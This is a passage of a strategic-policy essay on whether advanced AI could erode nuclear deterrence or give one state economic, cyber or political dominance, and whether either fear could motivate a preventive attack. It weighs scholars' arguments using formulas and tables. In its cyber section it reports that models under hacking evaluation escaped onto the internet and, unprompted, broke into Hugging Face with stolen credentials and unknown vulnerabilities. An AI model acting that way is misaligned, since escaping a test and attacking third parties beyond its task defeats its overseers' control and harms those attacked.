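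Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less certain than Fearon about the technology. Fearon's argument is meant to cover everything from today's models to superintelligence, and does not depend much on how soon more advanced AI arrives. Fearon does think a short timeline could be more destabilising, because it could bring panicked responses and, especially, unregulated malicious uses of AI. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think speed could endanger the deterrent itself. They compare how fast AI progress turns into military advantage with how fast threatened states adapt. If the advantage comes faster, there is a period when a previously safe deterrent is vulnerable. They think political and institutional obstacles would slow an attacker even then, but Lalwani says a very fast takeoff "could really change the calculus".

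Goldstein and Salib are further from Fearon. They call nuclear deterrence, rather than AGI itself, the most important element of the race, but do not say whether deterrence will survive. If it failed, they think the one remaining nuclear power could demand tribute from other countries or annex large parts of the world. They also worry that a country that expected to win any war while it alone had AGI would be tempted to start one before its rivals caught up. And they give more weight than Fearon to what an intact deterrent would not prevent. An AGI superpower could start proxy wars with impunity, which might make war more common around the world without making all-out nuclear war much more likely.

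These writers mostly ask how AI could change the balance of power, but their answers imply different motives for attacking. If Fearon is right, a well-informed government would not attack at all. If Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right, a government might have reason to attack when AI was advancing faster than the government could protect its forces. Goldstein and Salib leave open both that deterrence could fail and that the country could suffer a long series of defeats abroad, but only the failure of deterrence would threaten the country's survival.

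### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Fearon doubts that a disarming strike would work, more because of its complexity than because of any single technology. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons almost simultaneously, and thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as planned. Nobody can rehearse this against the real target, so even a superintelligent adviser could not reliably estimate its chance of success. Edward Geist of RAND, whose 2023 book on AI and nuclear warfare Fearon draws on, argues that combining data from so many sensors, against an enemy that uses decoys and deception, may be a problem that no computer could solve. Winter-Levy is not sure that the problem is unsolvable, but agrees that it is extremely hard.

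A small calculation shows how much confidence an attacker would need. Suppose that ten submarines are at sea, and that the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and sinking each of them, independently of the others. The chance of getting all ten is only about 60 per cent. According to the formula for a nuclear standoff in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the smallest prize that would make a first strike worthwhile is

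V* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π

where π is the chance of complete success, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of mounting the attack. If D is 100 and I is 1, a 60 per cent chance of success requires a prize worth about 68. At 95 per cent, a prize of about 6 would be enough. To reach 95 per cent overall, however, the attacker would need a 99.5 per cent chance against each submarine, and leaders would have to trust a figure that nobody could test.

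A defence against nuclear attack does not have to find anything in advance, but it has to deal with countermeasures that are often cheap, including decoys, missiles that change course in flight, and attacks from unexpected directions. By Pimpale's count, the United States has only 44 suitable interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at every incoming missile, and their misses were independent, it would stop about 96 per cent of them but run out after eleven missiles. Even a perfect missile defence might not be enough. Fearon points out that smugglers move huge volumes of drugs across well-guarded borders, and thinks that a desperate state might bring in small nuclear devices the same way. Goldstein and Salib imagine a threat that no missile defence could stop, in which a state would set off a large stockpile on its own remote territory and the resulting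 nuclear winter would harm the attacker too.

Pimpale makes the most detailed case on the other side, arguing that arsenals have been safe until now mainly because threatening them costs so much. In the AI Frontiers article, Pimpale gives the example of a $10 million interceptor used against a $1 million missile, which puts the defender at a disadvantage. If AI did most of the design and engineering work and the interceptor's price fell to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage. The same savings might pay for radar satellites that spot the faint wakes of submarines, underwater drones that follow them, and around 100,000 interceptors in orbit. The attacker could also strike in peacetime, when most submarines are in port and Russia's and China's mobile missiles are in their garrisons, so only a few submarines would be hard to find. Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough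 lead in AI could be ready in two to five years.

Others share this concern. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, writes that AI, combined with sensors in space, drones and hacked phones, can now track moving targets that used to be safe, including submarines and many missiles. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that Hendrycks and colleagues expect advanced cyberwarfare that might completely disable a retaliatory force. But Bracken adds that no technological advantage lasts very long, because others copy it or find something better. Lonergan, in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), sees a great deal of hype in such claims, especially those from people who work in the AI industry.

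It still seems unlikely that leaders could rely on a strike to destroy a large, well-managed arsenal. The main obstacles are uncertainty and deception, which cheaper hardware does not remove. Pimpale's case is stronger for an arsenal that is small or whose owner is slow to react. The size of the lead also matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that had only today's systems, but give no such advantage over a rival one step behind, which could steal the leader's models and use them to protect its own forces. A strike that would probably destroy most of a rival's weapons, but might leave it a few, is much easier to imagine than a reliable one.

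### Deterrents that weaken without failing

Nuclear strategists have long disagreed about how much it would matter if a state could destroy most of its rival's weapons, as Winter-Levy explains in the 80,000 Hours interview. Many academics hold that even if AI could help a state destroy 90 per cent of them, it would hardly matter, because the remaining tenth would still devastate the attacker. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. They argue that a state's threats to escalate become more credible if the other side believes it could limit the damage in this way.

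If damage limitation works, a partial loss of the deterrent changes how much nuclear risk each side should accept. Suppose AI cuts the stronger state's expected loss in a nuclear war from 100 to 20, and the rest of the earlier example stays the same. The table gives the highest risk each side should accept in two disputes. The top row is the dispute over the weaker state's government. The bottom row is a dispute over something less important, such as an island, that is worth 10 to the weaker state and 5 to the stronger one.

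| Dispute | Weaker state | Stronger state, before erosion | Stronger state, after erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival of the weaker state's government | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| A disputed island | 9% | 5% | 20% |

The weaker state can still run more risk than its rival when its survival is at stake. It used to have the advantage in a dispute over the island, but no longer does. Its arsenal still prevents conquest but protects fewer of its other interests than before. Its government would have lost part of its deterrent and would experience that loss as a kind of dominance by its rival, so fear of disarmament and fear of dominance are harder to separate here than Fearon's argument suggests.

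Fearon accepts that AGI might make a first strike more likely to succeed against forces as they are deployed today, but replies that states will change their forces. They can build more decoys, isolate their command systems more strictly from outside networks, or give submarine crews printed tables of random codes that hackers cannot reach. Fearon also reports a suggestion that, if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no foreign navy could follow. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defence.

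Fearon also doubts that leaders would attempt a first strike even if their ability to carry one out improved, because few political gains would be worth the risk. The Cold War gives this some support. Pimpale describes a secret 1983 American study that found that, on generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. Pimpale also says that the US Navy could track almost all Soviet missile submarines at the time. Winter-Levy makes a more modest claim about the tracking and says it never came close to allowing a disarming strike. In either case, the United States did not attempt one.

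These replies are persuasive about an actual nuclear attack. They do less to answer the worry about bargaining, since a stronger state could use its improved position without firing anything. A full recovery of the deterrent would answer that worry, but it may be slow. Pimpale expects the leader in AI to overcome new countermeasures faster than its rival can produce them, and Fearon admits that the speed of the response depends on political and organisational circumstances. But Winter-Levy stresses that many countermeasures need no advanced technology. A state can hang netting over roads or drive its launchers faster, and the attacker has to be nearly certain that it has seen through every countermeasure.

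Countermeasures are also an alternative to attacking the rival's AI programme. A government that could restore its deterrent by spending more on submarines would be foolish to bomb data centres in a nuclear-armed country. Under the threshold rule described earlier, the loss avoided by an attack includes only damage that countermeasures could not repair. Even a real threat to the deterrent may therefore not justify an attack, unless the threat grows faster than the state can respond or the response is itself too dangerous.

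Some responses would be dangerous. Winter-Levy mentions that driving launchers faster, or communicating less to avoid interception, would make accidents more likely. Hiding weapons in a rival's cities would be worse, because their discovery could start a war. Fearon acknowledges that states may face greater risks as they try to restore their deterrents, but considers the effort feasible and better than the alternatives. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* is more critical of one likely method, reducing human control over launch decisions. Several nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in control of these decisions, but they have not agreed on what that means and have no way to enforce it.

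### A crisis in which forces look vulnerable

A country whose deterrent is secure enough for ordinary times may still fear for it during a confrontation. Fearon considers this a more likely danger than a planned first strike. If each side suspects that the other could gain by shooting first, each has a reason to shoot before it loses the chance. Rendall and colleagues add that even unjustified fears can make governments quick to shoot. They also note that both sides could begin a confrontation overconfident if one has secretly penetrated the other's networks.

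AI could make this worse because rivals may be unable to see some of its uses. Winter-Levy notes that a rival would see thousands of new sensors going into the ocean or a vast missile defence under construction, and could start to respond. It might not notice that an opponent had found a much better way to analyse existing satellite images. A government could then learn of its weakness during a crisis or, with no means of checking, wrongly conclude that it was weak. If it sent its mobile missiles out of their garrisons to protect them, its opponent might take this as preparation for an attack.

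An attack on the AI programme might not help. Once the crisis had begun, the rival would already have its trained models, sensors and missiles, and destroying some data centres would leave most of that threat in place. The attack would also give the rival a reason to use its nuclear advantage immediately. A government that feared such a crisis would have to attack years in advance, when it could not be sure the crisis would ever happen and would still have time for countermeasures. Fearon proposes making second-strike forces more robust, since neither calculated first strikes nor crisis fears can be ruled out completely. That seems right for a state with a few years to prepare, but the case for it is weaker if AI progress is so fast that the state has only months.

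### Threats that nobody believes

A nuclear arsenal protects only what its owner would plausibly risk a nuclear war to keep. Goldstein and Salib point out that the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Ukraine did not matter enough to Americans to make a nuclear threat believable. Nuclear powers generally keep nuclear weapons out of proxy wars, so an AGI superpower could expect to win many such wars.

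Threats of nuclear retaliation can fail even when they are meant to protect the arsenal itself. Kritik Bakis' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* recounts Operation Spider's Web, in which Ukraine used cheap drones to destroy Russian strategic bombers. Moscow had long insisted that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response, and Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, attacked anyway. This is evidence against the view that a nuclear arsenal reliably protects whatever its owner says it protects. It might also encourage an attack on an AI programme, because leaders who saw Ukraine destroy part of a nuclear force without suffering nuclear retaliation may assume that they could do the same to a rival's data centre. But the bombers were only one part of Russia's arsenal, and Ukraine was already at war, so the comparison with an unprovoked strike on a great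 power is loose.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) suggests that AI might make nuclear threats more credible. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, calls automated retaliation perhaps the ultimate way to do this, since nobody could lose their nerve at the last moment. But it is hard to imagine a government trusting a machine to start a nuclear war over a disputed island. Automation might help a weak state protect its survival, which its arsenal already protects quite well, but do little for its less vital interests.

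Fearon admits that AGI could matter for such interests. The first state to exploit it on the battlefield might seize marginal territory, and better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Fearon does not consider this particularly new in the history of military technology. He guesses that AGI would favour defenders once more than one state had it, because attacking troops must expose themselves to cross open ground. That would do little to reassure a state whose rival got AGI first.

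Fearon could make a stronger reply. If a government would not risk nuclear war to defend an interest under direct threat, it should not take the same risk years earlier by attacking a rival's AI programme. A disputed island, for example, does not become more valuable because the threat to it lies in the future. On this reasoning, the motive for preventive attack has the same limits as nuclear deterrence, and only interests worth a nuclear war could justify a strike that might cause one.

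The reply works for a missile strike on another nuclear power's territory, but it is less convincing for covert sabotage, which carries a much smaller nuclear risk and could be worth attempting for a smaller gain. The reply also depends on weighing each interest separately. A state that expected to lose one island, one ally or one proxy war might well do nothing. If it expected to lose nearly all of them over twenty years, the combined loss could matter far more to its leaders than any single loss, even though none of them alone would have justified a nuclear threat.

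## Could economic, cyber or political dominance be enough while nuclear weapons still work?

Losing a long series of allies, islands and proxy wars might give a government reason to attack, but it would first have to believe that AI could cause so many losses. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI exists or is imminent and examines what the United States or China could do with it. Neither country would automatically become dominant, because it would have to apply AGI to specific valuable tasks at a competitive cost, which CNAS warns could sometimes prove unworkable.

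CNAS describes five routes by which AGI could change the balance of power. The last column of the table gives an obstacle to each route, and several of these obstacles come from Fearon's chapter in Kreps and colleagues.

| Route | How it could shift power | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth and productive capacity | One economy outgrows the other | The rival copies the technology, or chips and electricity run short |
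| Influence over the global information environment | One state shapes what foreign publics and officials believe | People stop trusting any source, including that state |
| New military capabilities | Better weapons, targeting and hacking | Factories and armed forces take years to absorb new ideas |
| Misalignment or loss of control | AI harms the state that built it | Developers keep control, or the harm falls on both sides |
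| Downstream political effects | Social upheaval weakens one state more than the other | The upheaval is worse in the country that leads |

A state might fear loss of control over its own AI as much as over a rival's. The other routes could lead to economic, cyber or political dominance, and a nuclear arsenal protects against some of these better than others.

### Outgrowing a rival

Economies normally grow slowly, partly because people take decades to raise and train. AI that did the work of people could be copied in minutes. Growth would still be limited by chips, power and factories, but the AI could help to build more of them. It could also do research, which would make each generation of machines more productive than the last. In 2024, *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, suggested that growth might reach tens of per cent a year, enough for the leaders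 to leave everyone else far behind within a decade.

Suppose two economies start out equal, and one grows at 20 per cent a year while the other grows at 3 per cent. After ten years the first is about 6.2 times its original size and the second about 1.3 times, so the leader's economy is 4.6 times as large as the follower's. After twenty years it is 21 times as large. If both began by spending 2 per cent of their output on their armed forces, and the leader kept to that share, the follower would have to spend 9 per cent to match it after ten years and more than 40 per cent after twenty, which no country could sustain in peacetime.

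The follower in this example is a third richer than it was ten years earlier, and it may also be buying cheaper goods and better medicines from the leader. A government that cared only about its people's standard of living would have little to complain about. The economic motive for attack therefore depends on what the leader could do with its greater wealth, such as buy weapons, win over allies or make other countries dependent on its technology.

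Growth of 20 per cent would also be far above anything measured so far. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, cites a JPMorgan estimate that AI-related investment added 1.1 percentage points to American growth in the first half of 2025, more than consumer spending did. But the money went into building AI, mostly before the AI had done much work, so the figure is weak evidence of how fast an economy could grow once machines did most of its labour. The example also requires one country to grow 17 percentage points faster than the other for a decade, and China was investing heavily too.

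### When a temporary lead becomes lasting

Leads in technology have usually faded as rivals copied the leader. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written that with AI "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Hendrycks and Khoja quote the remark as evidence that other states cannot safely assume an AI lead will fade. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study, Sytsma (2026) works out the conditions under which Amodei would be right. Sytsma uses the term "decisive economic advantage" to mean a self-reinforcing lead that the follower cannot offset through its own policies soon enough to matter.

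Sytsma models two blocs and tracks the leader's advantage in the quality of its technology, how widely it uses AI, and how much hardware it has to run AI. If investment responds quickly and hardware is plentiful, the leads in quality and use multiply together. A bloc with technology twice as good and twice as much effective labour, counting both people and AI, would have four times its rival's income.

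The leads can also feed each other. Wider use produces data and experience that improve the technology, and better technology encourages wider use. Let x be the lead in technology and z the lead in use, both measured in logarithms. Once the initial head start is over, and as long as hardware is plentiful, they change each year according to

change in x = βz − f₁x

change in z = ρx − f₂z

Here β is how strongly use improves technology, ρ is how strongly technology encourages use, and f₁ and f₂ are the rates at which the two leads fade as the follower catches up. The gap keeps widening if

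βρ > f₁f₂

Suppose both leads fade at a rate of 0.2 a year and the leader's income starts at twice the follower's. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the product on the left is smaller than the one on the right, and after ten years the leader is only about 1.3 times as rich. If both are 0.3, the leader is 6.6 times as rich by then, and the gap is still growing. The size of the head start affects how large the gap becomes, but not whether it grows or shrinks.

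A shortage of chips or power slows this loop down, because the leader cannot use as much AI as it would like. But it can spend its higher income on more hardware, which lets it use more AI and earn more. With investment responding quickly, the lead then lasts if

βμ > f₁(f₃ − μ)

where μ is how strongly extra income goes into hardware and f₃ is the rate at which a lead in hardware fades. Sytsma chose the range for μ to match AI infrastructure spending of between 0.3 and 10 per cent of GDP. If f₁ and f₃ are both 0.2, a leader that reinvests 5 per cent needs β to be above 0.6, while one that reinvests 10 per cent needs only 0.2. A shortage that at first holds the leader back can therefore end up protecting it.

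These conditions give four regimes, depending on whether hardware is scarce and how quickly investment responds to higher productivity.

| | Hardware plentiful | Hardware scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Investment responds quickly | Lead lasts if use and technology strengthen each other faster than they fade | Lead lasts if the leader turns income into hardware fast enough |
| Investment responds slowly | Same condition, but the income gap opens later | Lead lasts if income, hardware and technology strengthen one another despite the delays |

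Neither loop is necessary if AI improves itself so quickly that a lead in technology grows on its own. In that case f₁ is negative, and the gap widens even if wider use doesn't improve the technology.

Since nobody knows the true values, Sytsma simulated 4,000 races with values drawn at random from wide ranges and head starts of three months to two years. In about a fifth of them, the follower caught up or was on course to do so. In just over a quarter, the gap was set to widen, but after twenty years the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer. In the other half, the leader became at least a hundred times as rich as the follower within twenty years. If a leader a hundred times as rich reinvested a tenth of its income in hardware, it would spend ten times the follower's GDP on hardware every year.

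Self-improving AI was present in 96 per cent of the simulated races that produced a hundredfold gap. The ranges used in the simulations made it common, and about five-eighths of all the races should have included it. Only around one in twenty of the races without it produced a hundredfold gap. The fear of being outgrown therefore depends heavily on whether AI research will speed itself up. The simulations assume this rather than test it, so their results are not a forecast that extreme dominance has an even chance of happening.

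Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. The economies growing at 20 and 3 per cent would reach that gap in ten to eleven years. One package of measures combined tight controls on advanced chips with limits on the leader's supply chains and construction. If AI was not improving itself, a medium-strength version of the package prevented a hundredfold gap in about two-thirds of the cases that would otherwise have reached one. If AI was improving itself, even the strongest version prevented that gap in only 12 per cent of cases and otherwise delayed it by a little over a year. Restricting the leader's sales in other countries was much less effective.

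These were economic and technological controls, not missile strikes, and Sytsma does not recommend any particular policy. But the results provide the best economic case for an early attack. A government that waited until the gap appeared in growth statistics might act too late, while one that acted earlier would be relying on a forecast about self-improvement that could easily be wrong.

The model also leaves out much of what a follower would do. It excludes alliances and trade between the blocs, and it assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that catching up gets no easier as the gap grows. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, the gap would level off, though perhaps with the leader very far ahead. A follower could also steal the technology. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China develops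 it first, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax. If theft is that easy, a lead would be hard to keep, and destroying the laboratories would also destroy the technology a follower could steal.

Sytsma says that calling an economic advantage decisive is not a claim about coercion, and that whether such an advantage would lead to political or military dominance depends partly on deterrence. Economic interest can still be a reason for lesser hostile acts. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other whatever the other does. Cooperation would give the most economic growth, but both sides choose sabotage. A one-round Prisoner's Dilemma always ends that way, so the result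 depends on the assumption that sabotage benefits the side that commits it. That assumption seems reasonable for covert sabotage, but less so for an attack that might start a nuclear war.

### A rival inside the networks

A government might worry more about how much of its country a rival could shut down than about how rich the rival became. Power stations, ports, banks and armed forces all depend on software with undiscovered flaws. If one state's AI could find these flaws far faster than the other state could repair them, the first state could read its opponent's negotiating instructions, freeze payments or ground aircraft whenever it chose. A few demonstrations would be enough to make the other side cautious.

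An incident in July 2026 made this easier to imagine. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, OpenAI disclosed that models being tested on their hacking skills had found a way onto the internet. To complete the test, they used stolen credentials and previously unknown vulnerabilities to break into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Nobody had told them to attack the company, and models that can do this without being told to could presumably do much more under a government's direction.

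The Hugging Face incident shows that AI systems can find new flaws and combine several steps of an attack without a person guiding each one, but it does not show that they can enter well-defended military networks or stay in them for years. CSIS thought the threat was changing fast enough to run a tabletop exercise on 21 July with members of the US House committees on homeland security and on competition with the Chinese Communist Party.

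Codebreaking could make a state even more vulnerable. Banks, governments and armed forces use encryption to keep messages secret and to prove who sent them. If a rival's AI found a weakness in a widely used method, the rival could read messages it had recorded years earlier and forge new instructions without leaving any sign of a break-in. The printed tables of random codes that Fearon suggests for protecting launch orders would still work, because properly random codes that are used only once have no pattern for a computer to find. But nobody could run a banking system on printed tables, so a breakthrough in codebreaking could leave a country's nuclear deterrent working while exposing almost everything else to its rival.

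Fearon accepts that a state's conventional military operations would become much more effective, at least for a while, if it could use AGI to find every intrusion into its own systems while disabling its enemy's command, communications and surveillance. He does not know whether this is realistic, or whether a state could do it without the enemy noticing beforehand. A government that believed its rival could do this would have to expect to lose any war in which it did not use nuclear weapons.

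Fearon thinks the effect might be mildly peaceful if both sides can get into each other's systems. An officer whose radar fails cannot tell whether an enemy caused the failure, so neither side can be confident that a complex operation will go as planned. The danger comes from a one-sided advantage, though even that might not last. The same AI that finds a flaw for an attacker can find it for a defender, and a state a few months behind could use its own models to repair its software. It would be in more trouble if it were several years behind or could not replace old equipment quickly enough.

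Nuclear weapons may also deter the worst cyberattacks. Hendrycks and Khoja note that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive attack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. They use this example to show that a threat can work without a precise red line, but it also weakens part of the case for attacking a rival's AI programme. If the threat of nuclear war can keep a rival from shutting down the grid today, it may still do so when the rival has better tools.

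The threat of nuclear retaliation would be less useful against smaller intrusions. No government would start a nuclear war over stolen trade secrets, a day without card payments or a politician's leaked messages, and the victim may not know who was responsible. A rival with much better AI could make such incidents routine, and the victim would have to put up with them or reply in kind. Replying in kind might work quite well, since a country that ran its whole economy on AI would have a lot to lose from disruption.

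Attacking a rival's AI programme would do little to remove access the rival already had to a government's networks. Software hidden in a power station's controls would stay there after the data centres were destroyed. To prevent such access, the government would have to act before its rival had the tools, when it could still protect itself by repairing its networks. Repairs are slow and expensive, but they do not risk a nuclear war, and they also protect against criminals and other states.

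### Fear for the regime

Leaders may care as much about staying in power as about their country's position in the world, and a nuclear arsenal is a poor defence against political collapse. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 with thousands of nuclear warheads ready for use, but it had no invader to threaten with them. Chinese leaders, who have studied that collapse closely, could fear something similar if a foreign rival gained much more influence over what Chinese citizens and officials believed.

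People increasingly ask AI systems for news, advice and explanations. A state whose companies supplied those systems to most of the world could favour its own view of events without publishing any propaganda, and few users would notice. This is roughly what CNAS means by consolidated influence over the global information environment. Each side fears the other gaining this influence. CNAS advises the United States to limit the reach of authoritarian digital infrastructure and to offer other countries versions of AGI that are compatible with democracy.

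Fearon expects distrust rather than mass persuasion, but distrust could be dangerous too. States, small groups and individuals could run campaigns that spread it until governments struggled to do anything that required public cooperation. Elected governments have some practice living with distrust, but a one-party state, which claims to speak for the whole country, might find it almost as dangerous as public belief in a foreign message.

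Threatening nuclear retaliation would be absurd in most of these cases. Even if a government could prove that a foreign state had encouraged its citizens' opinions, it could not credibly threaten to destroy cities in response.

Attacking an AI programme might not help. If small groups can run these campaigns, as Fearon expects, destroying a rival government's most advanced models would leave many other sources of subversion in place. A regime that feared foreign AI could also block it, as China already does with many foreign websites, at far less risk. And an attack would give the rival government a reason to try much harder to undermine the regime that ordered it. Preventive force makes little sense here unless leaders believe that only one project, far ahead of all others, will be able to persuade people on a large scale.

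Leaders might also fear losing their country's rank. Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, thinks the incentives for a preventive attack could look very strong to leaders who expected falling behind in AI to threaten either their state's survival or its position as a leading power. A state could lose that position while its nuclear deterrent still worked. France and Britain are secure nuclear powers, but neither decides what happens in the western Pacific. An American or Chinese government might see a decline to the position of France or Britain as a disaster, even if life there stayed fairly comfortable.

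Mueller adds that a state which already had AGI might attack to keep its lead over its competitors. Such a state would have no immediate reason to fear for its nuclear deterrent, and would be acting to preserve its own dominance or to avoid being overtaken later. The fear of dominance can therefore motivate the leader as well as the country behind it.

AGI may not change any country's rank so suddenly. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, expects AGI to add to existing security conditions, much as earlier information technologies did, and thinks nuclear weapons are the wrong comparison. The internet made some countries richer and gave all of them new ways to spy on each other, but it did not reorder the great powers in a few years. If AGI follows the same path, governments will have time to adapt. The comparison with earlier information technologies is weaker for AI that can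 do research and run factories, because none of those technologies could develop its own successor.

### Faster invention of every kind of weapon

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that dominance would be intolerable because the dominant state could develop and field new breakthroughs faster than anyone else. They mention several possible superweapons, but say this ability matters more than any particular weapon. Most military advantages are, in their words, "costly but bearable", because the other side can study a new weapon and find a way to counter it. A state with sole access to superintelligence could have its next weapon ready before rivals had countered the last one.

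A state's exposure depends on how quickly its rival produces new weapons. Suppose, for illustration, that the state needs two years to counter each major new weapon. If its rival produces one every five years, the state is exposed for two years out of every five. If the rival produces one every six months, the state faces four weapons at any given time that it cannot yet counter, and repairing the damage from any one of them would not restore the balance.

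If each new weapon had a 5 per cent chance of endangering the state's nuclear forces, the chance of at least one doing so within ten years would be about 10 per cent at the slower pace and 64 per cent at the faster one. Leaders could accept that no weapon now in view threatened their deterrent and still doubt that it would survive the decade. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that a state with superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Part of what they present as a fear of dominance is therefore a fear of being disarmed later, by means nobody has thought of yet.

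Hendrycks and Khoja think states could not be talked out of this fear. They say an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND call threats to sabotage AI projects unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is what is unilateral and coercive, and that sabotage is a form of self-defence that preserves some balance of power. They expect international norms to change as the stakes become clear, and say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

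The self-defence argument is most convincing when a government is openly trying to gain power over everyone else. Many AI projects will look different. A private company that builds better models to sell may give its country an enormous advantage without attacking anyone. If becoming much richer or more inventive counted as aggression, any state in relative decline could call its own attack defensive.

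Fearon responds to claims about rapid invention by arguing that an idea still has to be turned into a weapon. Suppose AGI worked out how to make swarms of drones fight extremely well. Somebody would still have to build the factories, organise production and settle what Fearon calls "a thousand tiny policy decisions", many of them involving people who disagree or hide what they know. The armed forces would then have to learn to use the drones. Fearon suspects that the most important military effect of AGI may be to make one country's defence industry much more efficient than anyone else's, and that this will depend more on the quality of its government than on the AI.

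This is a good reason to expect delay, which gives a threatened state time to watch and prepare. But delay does not necessarily reduce the rate at which new weapons arrive. If every invention took five years to reach the battlefield, and a new one appeared every six months, the first would arrive after five years and the others would follow at six-month intervals. The rate would be lower only if factories and armed forces could handle just a few new weapons at a time. That is the case today, but a country that had automated much of its industry might not be limited in the same way.

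### Subordination without invasion

Fearon answers all these fears by arguing that neither new weapons nor a richer economy would give an AGI power control of a nuclear state, which can meet any threat to its vital interests with the risk of nuclear war. Those who fear dominance can reply that a rival could subordinate a state without invading it, by making demands that are each too small to justify a large risk of nuclear war. Suppose the state would lose 100 in a nuclear war and 2 by conceding a demand. By the earlier formula for an auction in risk, it should run a risk of no more than about 2 per cent to resist. Conceding twenty such demands would bring a total loss of 40, and to resist all of them together the state should accept a risk of almost 29 per cent. The rival can avoid that stronger resistance by making the demands one at a time.

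States have long known about this tactic, and AI does not automatically make it succeed. If each demand is worth 2 to the rival as well, the rival should also accept only about a 2 per cent risk, and its greater wealth doesn't change that. The target can announce that it will treat the next small demand as if everything depended on it, though others may not believe this. Fearon's claim that coercion has limits seems right even for small demands when the target is a large country that can feed itself and defend its borders with conventional forces.

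The reply is stronger when the rival makes no demand. Suppose a rival with AGI sells the best medicines, machines and software in the world. Other countries align their laws with its standards, its competitor's allies form closer ties with it, and the competitor's own companies come to rely on its AI. After fifteen years, the competitor may find that it cannot impose sanctions, build a coalition or even run its hospitals without the rival's cooperation, although nobody ever made a threat that it could refuse. Nuclear weapons deter actions by an identifiable opponent, but here the decisive actions were ordinary choices made by thousands of customers and dozens of governments.

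A state could plausibly become subordinate in this way despite its nuclear weapons. But the process is slow, parts of it are voluntary, and the state could reverse some of it by building its own industries. It would also keep control of its territory, police and laws. All this makes the loss smaller than the loss of a nuclear deterrent. The exception would be a gap that kept widening, as in Sytsma's simulations with self-improving AI, because the state's industries would then fall further behind every year.

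The illustrative example in the discussion of preventive war gives a rough idea of how large a loss would justify an attack. With nuclear war counted as a loss of 100, and a rival certain to succeed if left alone, an overt strike was worthwhile only if it prevented a loss of more than about 42, while covert sabotage was worthwhile for anything above 10. Losing some influence abroad might fall between the two, giving a government reason to sabotage a rival's AI programme but not to bomb it. Permanent subordination could exceed 42 for leaders who thought it would end their rule. On these figures, a missile strike would then make sense to them even if they had complete confidence in their nuclear forces.

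Sabotage might not require much fear. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology, even when little is at stake. They also suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. If it went to war for this reason while that arsenal was secure, fear of dominance would have been enough. But they offer no evidence that Russian leaders think this way, and a country with such a large arsenal would also have good reason to wait until it knew whether the threat was real.

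CNAS, an American think tank, recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, presented this in the technology magazine Futurism as a call to consider attacking Chinese data centres. An exercise would not commit the United States to an attack, and the participants might well conclude that one would be foolish. But the dangers CNAS lists are mostly economic, informational and political, which suggests that its analysts see possible reasons to intervene besides the loss of the American deterrent.

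It is less clear that Beijing sees AGI the same way. CNAS finds that AGI is moving up China's list of priorities, but that the goal of building it does not shape Chinese developers' work the way it does in Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will. Leaders who expect AI to be a useful industrial technology that spreads gradually through factories and offices would have little reason to fear that an American lead would subordinate them. They might suddenly come to fear it if American growth or hacking began to resemble what AGI enthusiasts had predicted.

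## Can leaders tell one fear from the other?

Suppose Chinese leaders came to fear an American lead in AI. Their intelligence services would be reporting on a single AI programme, which might deprive China of its nuclear deterrent, let the United States dominate China while the deterrent still worked, or do neither. The leaders might have to decide whether to attack before they knew which.

### Why the two fears run together

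Superintelligence would be a general tool for invention, so nobody could be sure what a rival would invent with it. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people who speculate about whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. On this view, a government learns little from checking every known way of finding its submarines, because the method that mattered would be one it didn't know about. Fearon's complaint about imagining any capability at all applies here, but a cautious leader might still be alarmed simply because nobody could rule out disarmament.

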